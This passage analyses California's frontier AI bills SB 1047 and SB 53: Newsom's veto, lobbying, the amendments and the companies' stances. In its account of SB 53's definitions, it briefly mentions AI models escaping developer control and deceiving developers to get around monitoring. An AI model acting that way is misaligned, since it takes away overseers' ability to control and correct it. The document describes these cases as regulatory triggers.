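Use-based rules also have a practical disadvantage, because so many people use AI. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Dean Ball, who had criticised the bill, noted that California already made would-be government contractors document all their uses of generative AI, and feared that governments would keep adding disclosure forms and impact assessments. A broad use-based rule could apply to every clinic, school and employer in the state, whereas SB 1047 would have applied only to the few companies that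 could spend $100 million on training a model.

Newsom later found a rule based on use too broad. In 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots. According to the R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor*, he feared that its restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. Regulating by use can therefore still restrict harmless uses.

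Still, a hospital that relies on AI to choose treatments creates risks that the model's developer can't assess from a distance, and only a rule on the hospital would address them properly. Rules on developers and rules on how AI is used mostly deal with different harms, so California did not have to choose between them.

### Do dangerous small models justify a veto?

Critics replied that if the bill covered too few models, the legislature could have extended it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Mowshowitz, asked whether a single person in California believed Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for not being comprehensive enough. Michael Cohen, also quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener that the bill didn't go far enough, or started with large models and expanded the law later. Wiener said in KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with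 his office while the bill was going through the legislature.

A law that prevents some catastrophes is normally better than no law, so Newsom needed to show that covering only large models would do more harm than good. A false sense of security could do harm if it led legislators to think the problem was solved or companies to drop other precautions. He gave no evidence that either would happen. He also didn't name a small model that was already dangerous, although he wanted regulation of large models to rest on evidence.

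SB 1047 would itself have provided some of that evidence by requiring developers to record their tests, publish audit reports and report incidents. Even Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo, who opposed the bill, told the Assembly's speaker that they supported its public reporting requirements and whistleblower protections. Waiting for better evidence also carried a risk. In a response to the veto published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Calvin warned that catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly".

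Newsom's contrast between size and "actual risks" was also partly false, because SB 1047 used both. Size determined which developers had to investigate their models, and the results determined what safeguards the models needed and whether developers could release them. Actual risk could hardly have determined who had to investigate, because some duties began before training.

Newsom's defenders can fairly reply that a governor cannot rewrite a bill, so he could only accept SB 1047 with its faults or reject it. They can also point out that he kept pursuing the subject by asking Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to help develop new guardrails. This did not entirely reassure critics. Brice notes that Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million.

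The point about small models may also become more important over time. Ashwinee Panda, another commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, called it "remarkably prescient" because of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. A developer that distilled a dangerous frontier model into a cheap copy would probably have had no duties under SB 1047. This would gradually have made the bill less effective, and Newsom was right that the fixed cost threshold made it hard to adapt. But testing the original model would at least have given the state some warning of what smaller copies might soon be able to do.

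Extending the bill to small models would have burdened the start-ups and universities that opponents said they wanted to protect. Piper thought there were very good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping it easy for small companies to enter the market. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although he had criticised the bill for leaving small models out. Samuel Hammond, who had preferred a law limited to frontier models, predicted that SB 1047's opponents would regret rejecting one.

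A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which had the same supposed defect. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by excluding foundation models below the bill's compute threshold. Newsom still said in a release from the California Governor's Office (2025) that the law struck the right balance between protecting the public and letting the industry grow.

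Newsom could argue that a law based mostly on disclosure creates less false security because it promises the public less. But he signed SB 53 with a size threshold in it, so he did not consider such a threshold unacceptable in itself. The burden on developers probably mattered more to him in 2024 than his veto message suggests.

Stock prices give a little evidence of how heavy investors expected that burden to be. Mowshowitz reports that on 17 September 2024, after Newsom had expressed worry about the bill's "chilling effect", its chances of becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on the prediction market Polymarket. The share prices of the big AI companies hardly moved that day or on the first trading day after the veto. This suggests that investors did not expect SB 1047 to seriously damage companies like Nvidia. It is much weaker evidence about start-ups, whose shares the public cannot trade.

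### Who lobbied the governor?

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it passed. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), Zoe Lofgren led the group, which included Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. They argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios" at the expense of existing problems such as misinformation and deepfakes.

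Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this an "admittedly unusual move", since members of Congress rarely intervene in state legislation. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, found it surprising that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would try to obstruct a state.

In their letter of 19 August to the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo suggested controlling the physical tools that people need to make biological and other weapons. This is a sensible precaution with or without AI regulation, but it would not help against cyberattacks, which need no special materials. They also argued that Californians could still download an open-weight model published in another state. That was a fair point about developers with no business in California, but most of the leading American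 developers did substantial business there.

Companies and investors had more private ways to reach the governor. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece strongly opposed to the veto, reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Newsom's confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist. The investor Ron Conway, who owned stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly also lobbied hard against the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Conway was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall.

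The same article says that Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state between January and June 2024. That figure covers SB 1047 and dozens of other issues, so it does not show how much they spent on this bill.

Public opinion and many celebrities favored the bill. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The Chamber of Progress responded with an AI-generated rock song, urging him to "veto the chains that hold us down".

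A YouGov poll cited by Brice found that nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill. Another poll, which Ball had helped to word neutrally, found 62% in favour and 25% against. The second result is more reliable, but most people had probably given the bill little thought before they were polled.

Newsom was open about the pressure he faced over the bill. In September he watched two AI experts argue about it backstage at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, and wondered aloud whether to sign it. He later told the Los Angeles Times that his view of such a bill "depends on who the last person on the call was". After the veto, Marc Andreessen thanked him for "siding with California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute".

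The evidence that lobbying caused the veto is circumstantial. Newsom had signed other laws that the technology industry opposed, including one earlier that month limiting "addictive feeds" for children. In his veto message, he also disagreed with OpenAI and the House Democrats about whether California should act at all, which he had no need to do if he only wanted to please them. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials who could not predict the bill's effects may simply have heard so many warnings from industry that a veto seemed safer.

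The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate's 30 votes for the final bill would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short.

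## What does SB 53 require, and what was cut from it?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't set a standard that the plan has to meet. Legislators removed or weakened several provisions in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed the bill. The final law is still an upstream rule, because its duties fall on developers whatever their customers do with the models.

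### What did Newsom's working group recommend?

The three experts Newsom named after the veto, Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, led a working group that published its final report on 17 June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. Its approach was "trust but verify", meaning that developers should disclose what they know about their models and outsiders should be able to check it.

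Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence. The group counted simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as harm that had already happened. It pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. This directly answered the investors who had called catastrophic harms too theoretical to regulate. The group also thought the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Google thought a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might soon give significant help with major cyberattacks.

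The group began its case for transparency with how little developers disclosed. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. The group wanted more disclosure about training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and how people use the models. It generally preferred public disclosure to private reports because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm. It cited ExxonMobil as one warning, since the company's researchers had predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

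The group wanted independent testing as well as disclosure, because developers do not fully understand their own models. Bommasani and colleagues noted that many companies' terms of service prohibit this kind of research, and therefore recommended legal protection for outside researchers who look for safety flaws in good faith. They also recommended an incident reporting system, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, with a narrow definition of an incident that officials could widen as they learned more.

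The group partly agreed with Newsom's veto message about thresholds. It thought the amount of computation used in training was a poor measure of risk by itself, but useful as an easy first filter. It was more doubtful about thresholds based on a company's size. A small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, while a size threshold might cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Test results and numbers of users match the risks better, but nobody knows them until after training or release. Whatever measure legislators chose, the group wanted officials to be able to change it.

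None of this moved the duties from model developers to users. Some commenters on the draft had asked for rules on particular uses, which the group treated as outside its scope. The group's main recommendations differed in emphasis from SB 1047. They were about producing and checking information, and did not include a ban on releasing dangerous models.

### Who does SB 53 cover, and for which risks?

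The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

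SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, so its coverage does not shrink as computing gets cheaper.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

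- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrower than SB 1047's "critical harm." In the earlier example, a person uses a frontier model to attack the power grid and causes $600 million of damage. SB 1047 would have counted that as a critical harm. It falls outside SB 53's definition both because the damage is too small and because a person directed the attack.

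### What must developers do?

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, an account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects the model from theft, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from using the model internally. The developer must review the framework every year.

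The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics, but it requires each developer to follow the framework it has written. For example, a company has to test every model for help with biological weapons only if its framework promises to. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The arrangement closely resembles part of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but SB 53 leaves out Anthropic's rule on liability for catastrophes.

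A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic version is undemanding. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document many companies already publish with a model, can serve as the report.

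A transparency report covers only models that a developer has released, but a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule.

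Frontier developers of any size have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The office may let developers follow equivalent federal reporting rules instead, a safe harbour that SB 1047 did not have.

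SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers must not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, according to the full text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people within the company. If such an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.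 Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. Other employees must rely on existing law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, not dangers that break no law.

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a framework that is missing for a year might count as one violation or several. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

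### What did the September amendments remove?

SB 53 was stricter in the summer than in its final form. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding annual audits, which would start in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. It also proposed requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models in an emergency. The final law includes neither requirement.

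In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that legislators had made since then "to address opposition concerns". The opposition was mainly trade associations. The table shows the most important changes, with some details taken from the text of the two versions.

| Subject | SB 53 in July 2025 | After the amendments of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
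| Changes to which developers the law covers | The Attorney General can make them by regulation | Only the legislature can make them, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Excludes contractors |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Developers publish them | Developers send confidential summaries to the state |
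| Theft of a model's parameters | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Cyberattacks | Covers a model that conducts or assists in an attack | Covers a model that attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
| Misleading statements about risk | Prohibited | Prohibited unless reasonable and made in good faith |

Cutting the audits and the protection for contractors weakened the "verify" half of the working group's approach the most. Without an auditor, the state depends largely on employees to learn that a company has broken its own rules. Companies often hire outside specialists to try to make their models misbehave, and they may be the first to notice a problem. The committee's staff pointed out that SB 53 no longer protects these specialists if they report it. SB 53 also lacks the legal protection for independent researchers that the working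 group recommended.

The change on stolen models is also hard to justify on safety grounds. If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's parameters, the best time to tell the authorities is before anyone uses the copy. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft to the Office of Emergency Services until somebody has been hurt. Bommasani and colleagues had described protecting these parameters as a clear priority.

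Raising the revenue threshold moved SB 53 further from the advice of the group, which had warned against relying on company size. SB 53 applies the revenue test only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold, so it does not cover a supermarket chain trying out a chatbot. But as the group also warned, a size test can miss smaller developers. A company with $400 million in revenue could train one of the world's most powerful models and would not need a framework. In their findings, legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California might then need another law.

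Some of the September changes made the bill broader. The July version put no duties on developers below the revenue threshold, but the final law requires basic transparency reports and incident reports from every frontier developer. The amendments also lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50.

### How do the two bills compare?

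The table compares SB 53 as signed with the final text of SB 1047, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose model takes more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, and some large fine-tuners | Those who use more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million |
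| Harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage in some cases | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| General duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| Written plan | Must describe measures that would amount to reasonable care | Must cover ten topics, but the developer chooses its own standards |
| Security | Must be appropriate to the risks before training starts | The developer must describe its practices and follow them |
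| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No duty |
| Testing | Required before release and most internal use | The developer must follow its framework and publish summaries of its assessments |
| Dangerous models | No release or most internal use if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
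| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Employees responsible for managing these risks |
| Cloud providers | Must identify large customers and keep records | No duty |
| State oversight | A Board of Frontier Models, and an agency that can change the compute threshold | No board; the Department of Technology can only recommend changes |
| Maximum civil penalty on a developer for a safety violation | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent risk | $1 million per violation, with no need for harm, but only for large developers |

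SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047 overall, but it is stricter in a few places. SB 53 itself prohibits misleading statements about a developer's protocol, whereas SB 1047 prohibited them only if they already violated another state law. SB 53 also requires developers to report regularly to the state on risks from internal use of their models. The Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53 before any harm has occurred, which the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 had made very difficult.

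### A worked example: a model with $100 million of training compute

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue spends just over $100 million on computing to train a model, using slightly more than 10^26 operations. Both bills would apply. The company promises in its published plan to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, then skips the test to meet a launch date.

If the company's violation causes no harm and creates no imminent risk, it would probably not have led to a civil penalty or injunction under SB 1047. Under SB 53, the company faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework.

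Now suppose terrorists use the model to make a weapon that kills 60 people, and the Attorney General can show that the skipped test would have prevented it. Under SB 1047 the company would have faced a penalty of up to $10 million, or 10% of its computing cost, for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. Under SB 53 the maximum for breaking the framework is still $1 million. If the company had also claimed in its transparency report that it ran the test, and then failed to report the attack, those two additional violations could bring the total to $3 million.

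The gap grows with a model's computing cost. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the first penalty under SB 1047 could have been $100 million, while the maximum under SB 53 would still be $1 million. That is about 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest company that could owe it, which would have revenue just above $500 million.

If the company had never promised to run the test, a court could have decided under SB 1047 that a reasonable developer would have run it anyway, and the $10 million penalty would have been available after the attack. Under SB 53, the company might have broken no rule if its framework covered the required topics and it followed the framework, published honest reports and reported the attack on time. The victims' families could still sue for negligence under either bill, because both left existing legal remedies in place.

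### Is SB 53 an upstream rule?

SB 53 is a rule on model developers, because its duties begin with training or releasing a powerful model and apply whether customers use it to write emails or to design drugs. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for not accounting for how people use AI systems, but SB 53 doesn't account for it either. His office's press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), called the law "guardrails on the development of frontier artificial intelligence models".

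*California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a safety and transparency law. Most of its provisions are about transparency, but the duty to follow the framework goes further by turning a company's voluntary safety policy into a legal obligation. American regulators treat privacy policies similarly. They often can't tell a company what to promise customers, but they can punish it for breaking the promise.

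SB 53 therefore regulates a developer's honesty and consistency more than the danger of its models. A company could conclude that its new model posed a serious risk of catastrophe, publish a summary of that conclusion and release the model anyway, unless its own framework forbade the release. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release if the risk was unreasonable.

This also gives companies a reason to promise less, because each specific test or deadline in a framework adds a way to break the law. Publication creates some pressure in the other direction, since anyone can compare the frameworks, and a court hearing a negligence claim might hold an unusually weak one against the company that wrote it. The legislature seems to have known that disclosure alone would not be enough. It wrote in its findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not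 make due care a legal duty.

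## Which companies and investors accepted SB 53?

Anthropic was the only large AI developer to endorse SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked California to count certain federal and European commitments as compliance with state rules, and later denied that it had opposed the bill. Meta praised the bill mildly, Google left the argument to a trade group, and Microsoft and xAI seem to have said nothing. Andreessen Horowitz still objected to any state rule on how companies develop models.

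Some of these responses are better evidence of acceptance than others. A company that endorses a bill before the vote can help it pass, so it probably prefers the bill to no bill. A company that says nothing may be content, or may be leaving the opposition to its trade association. Praise after the governor has signed is weaker evidence, because the company has to obey the law anyway.

### Anthropic's endorsement

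Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, after legislators had removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty. It sent legislators a letter of support, and a lobbyist spoke on its behalf at the committee hearing on 11 September. Anthropic said that it would prefer federal rules but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic's main argument for SB 53 was that, without a law, a company that feared falling behind might cut back on testing or disclosure. If every large developer had to publish, none could gain an advantage by stopping. Anthropic also preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it thought had spoiled SB 1047.

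SB 53 would require fairly little change at Anthropic, which wrote in its endorsement that the bill would formalise practices it already followed. Rivals with less detailed plans would have more work to do. Anthropic may still have been sincere, but its support is mainly evidence that it would accept a legal duty to continue its existing practices.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though it also wanted the law to go further. It warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models. It wanted developers to disclose more about their tests, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. Shortly before the endorsement, legislators had instead simplified the disclosures and removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers.

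Anthropic's wish for more flexible regulators was a change from July 2024, when it had asked legislators to remove the proposed regulator from SB 1047. But it was not a complete reversal, because Amodei had suggested that August that detailed rules might make sense within two or three years.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) describes Anthropic's stated preference for federal rules as a departure from its earlier approach. The change was smaller than this description suggests, because Amodei had already accepted in 2024 that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle catastrophic misuse.

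### Did SB 53 give Anthropic what it had asked for?

SB 53 contains most of what Anthropic requested in July 2024, when it was proposing changes to SB 1047.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Developers publish a safety plan, and the state does not prescribe its contents | Mostly met: large developers choose their own standards, but must cover ten topics |
| The state can penalise false statements about the plan | Met, except for reasonable statements made in good faith |
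| Before a catastrophe, the state acts only on missing, ignored or misrepresented plans, or an imminent risk | Mostly met: penalties also cover failures to report, but there is no special power to act on an imminent risk |
| Developers share liability for a catastrophe if a defect in their plan contributed to it | Not included |
| Developers have 15 days to report an incident | Met, except that they have 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
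| No new regulator | Met |
| No duties on cloud providers | Met |
| Narrower whistleblower protection | Partly met: only employees who manage these risks qualify, but they can report serious dangers as well as violations |

California therefore adopted nearly every request that made the rules lighter, but left out the liability rule meant to compensate for the lighter rules. SB 53 only partly addresses Amodei's concern about companies that announce weak safety practices, because it requires them to follow their plans but not to improve them.

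Anthropic did not mention liability in its endorsement of SB 53, even among the three gaps it listed for future improvement. By 2025, liability was therefore probably a lower priority for Anthropic than disclosure, although a company can reasonably support a bill without repeating all its earlier requests.

### OpenAI's request for a safe harbour

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, wrote to Newsom on 11 August. He asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it did either of two things:

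- signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI;
- made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

The EU Code is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The federal agency Lehane meant was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models for national security risks. He never named SB 53, but he compared the EU Code with requirements "being contemplated in California", of which SB 53 was the obvious example.

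A safe harbour can be a sensible way to spare a developer that has written a long safety plan for Brussels from writing it again in a different format for Sacramento. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, distinguishes harmonisation, in which governments align their definitions and paperwork but can each enforce their own rules, from substitution, in which one set of rules replaces another. Lehane used the language of harmonisation, but he asked for substitution, which goes much further than avoiding duplicate work.

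In the earlier example, a company that skips a promised test of whether its model helps with biological weapons faces a penalty under SB 53. Lehane's proposal would have counted the same company as compliant if it had a CAISI agreement, even one that did not cover that test. Read literally, his wording required a company only to sign the EU Code, not to obey it, although OpenAI may have assumed that signatories would also obey it.

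OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to working with CAISI, so it would have met both conditions immediately. Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily handle. Large developers could then have complied through agreements elsewhere and small ones would have been exempt, so California could have enforced frontier safety duties against hardly any company.

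His strongest argument was that federal agencies can run tests that depend on secret information, while a state generally can't. But SB 53, like SB 1047, left testing to the developers.

Lehane also warned against creating a version of the California Environmental Quality Act for AI. The act requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and critics blame it for making housing much harder to build. The comparison is weak because SB 53 does not require anyone to approve a model before its release.

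Even so, the letter was a step towards accepting state regulation. In 2024 Kwon had opposed SB 1047 without suggesting a change that would satisfy OpenAI. A year later, Lehane described an arrangement OpenAI could accept, and said the company would consider being the first to sign up to a "California Approach".

Legislators gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted, a safe harbour in SB 53 for developers that follow federal rules on reporting incidents. Signing the EU Code does not qualify a developer for it, and a large developer with a CAISI agreement must still publish and follow its framework.

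### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

Jason Kwon said in October 2025 that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on harmonising it with other standards. His post appears in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, which is very critical of the company. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode who had summarised the 2024 amendments, replied to similar claims by accusing OpenAI of trying to "gut the bill".

Kwon was right about OpenAI's formal position. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not list the company among SB 53's opponents, and *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (POLITICO, 2025) says that OpenAI did not publicly oppose the bill. But Calvin was right about the effect of Lehane's proposal. Although OpenAI did not ask Newsom to veto the bill, it asked for an exception that would have released it from nearly all of the bill's duties.

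OpenAI also sought information about the bill's supporters. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena in August, while legislators were still considering SB 53. OpenAI issued the subpoena in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI requested, among other things, all documents and communications about SB 53 or the bill's potential effect on the company.

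Calvin called this intimidation. Kwon answered that subpoenas are routine, that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode, and that lawyers normally start with broad requests and then negotiate. Encode said Musk did not fund it and refused to hand over any documents.

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk better than for the request about SB 53, which was not limited to communications with him. By demanding private messages from the bill's supporters, OpenAI seems to have done more than offer comments, though the subpoena does not prove that the company wanted to defeat the bill.

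### The companies that stayed silent

At the September hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms weren't taking a position on SB 53. He said he couldn't speak for them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's list of supporters and opponents includes Anthropic but not OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI or Andreessen Horowitz.

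While SB 53 was on Newsom's desk, Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan told Zeff (2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*) that the company supported regulation that balances guardrails with innovation. He called the bill "a step in that direction", though with areas for improvement. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta as having no public stance, which is fair if a stance means a formal position, but omits this remark.

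Google does not seem to have commented on SB 53 in its own name. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, records Google's position through TechNet, a trade group that represents the company. Google's silence is harder to interpret than Meta's, because a company can avoid a public argument with the governor while its trade group opposes the bill.

The Institute found no public stance from xAI on SB 53. Musk had said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a much stricter bill, so his company's silence probably does not mean that it found SB 53's duties too heavy. Microsoft took no position on SB 1047 and has made no known statement on SB 53.

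OpenAI, Google and Meta had all sent critical letters about SB 1047, so their silence on SB 53 was still a change. Wiener told Zeff that some large laboratories were not supporting SB 53 but were "not at war with it", as they had been with SB 1047 in 2024. He thought this was because SB 1047 was "more of a liability bill" and SB 53 "more of a transparency bill".

That is probably much of the explanation, but politics may also have mattered. Wiener had worked with Newsom's office and based the bill on the report Newsom had commissioned. A company that expected Newsom to sign it had little to gain from fighting him in public, even if it disliked the bill.

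### Should the law follow a model's risk or a developer's size?

The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless amended. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had recorded much the same split in July, so the later cuts did not change these groups' formal positions. At the September hearing, the California Chamber's representative said the group was "still" opposed unless amended.

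In their joint letter, the three associations thanked Wiener for improving the bill and asked for further changes. They wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, more flexibility in the 15-day deadline, and no responsibility for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. They thought sending the state a summary of internal risks every three months was unnecessary and could expose sensitive information to hackers.

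Some of these requests were reasonable. A company that leaves a date out of a report should have a chance to fix it, although the $1 million fine the associations complained about was the maximum, and the actual amount depended on severity. Their argument that existing whistleblower law was enough is less convincing, because that law does little to protect employees who report dangers that aren't illegal.

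The associations' most surprising objection was that SB 53 focused on large developers. They argued that small companies can also build powerful and risky models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof. They wanted the bill's coverage to depend on "model risk, not developer size", and quoted a warning from Newsom's working group against thresholds based on company size. They said this position was consistent with the one they took on SB 1047.

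Opponents of SB 1047 spent much of 2024 warning that it would burden small companies. If legislators had removed SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, any smaller company that trained a frontier model would have had to write and follow a framework, and would have faced penalties for violations. The investors who had campaigned for "the little guy" would probably have objected to that.

The two complaints are compatible in principle, because a law could cover only dangerous models, regardless of the developer's size. The associations also had some basis for claiming consistency. The California Chamber had complained in 2024 that SB 1047 regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications, and the associations were not responsible for everything that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had said.

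The combination is much harder to achieve in practice, because somebody has to test small models to find out which are dangerous, and this testing costs small companies money. The associations' letter contains no proposed measure of model risk that would avoid the problem.

DeepSeek is also an awkward example. According to its published figures, the company trained its V3 model, the basis for its well-known R1, with about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a thirtieth of SB 53's compute threshold, so the law would not have covered the model even without a revenue test. Lowering the threshold enough to cover V3 would have made the law apply to many more developers.

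The associations were still right that the revenue test leaves a gap in the law. But they asked for lighter duties and more lenient enforcement as well as wider coverage, and they did not say they would support the bill if legislators changed only its coverage. According to the Future of Life Institute, TechNet also argued that SB 53's scope was too broad, which is hard to reconcile with a complaint that it left out too many developers.

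The industry disagreed about exempting smaller companies. Anthropic praised SB 53's exemptions, and OpenAI had asked Newsom for such exemptions in August. Lehane also thought Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws. If so, rewriting SB 53 to cover DeepSeek would have achieved little.

### Did investors change their minds?

Andreessen Horowitz's objection hardly changed between the two bills. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2 September 2025) sets out the firm's view that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. It adds that inaction by Congress does not entitle states to pass sweeping AI laws. Ramaswamy had made a similar constitutional argument in his 2024 letter about SB 1047.

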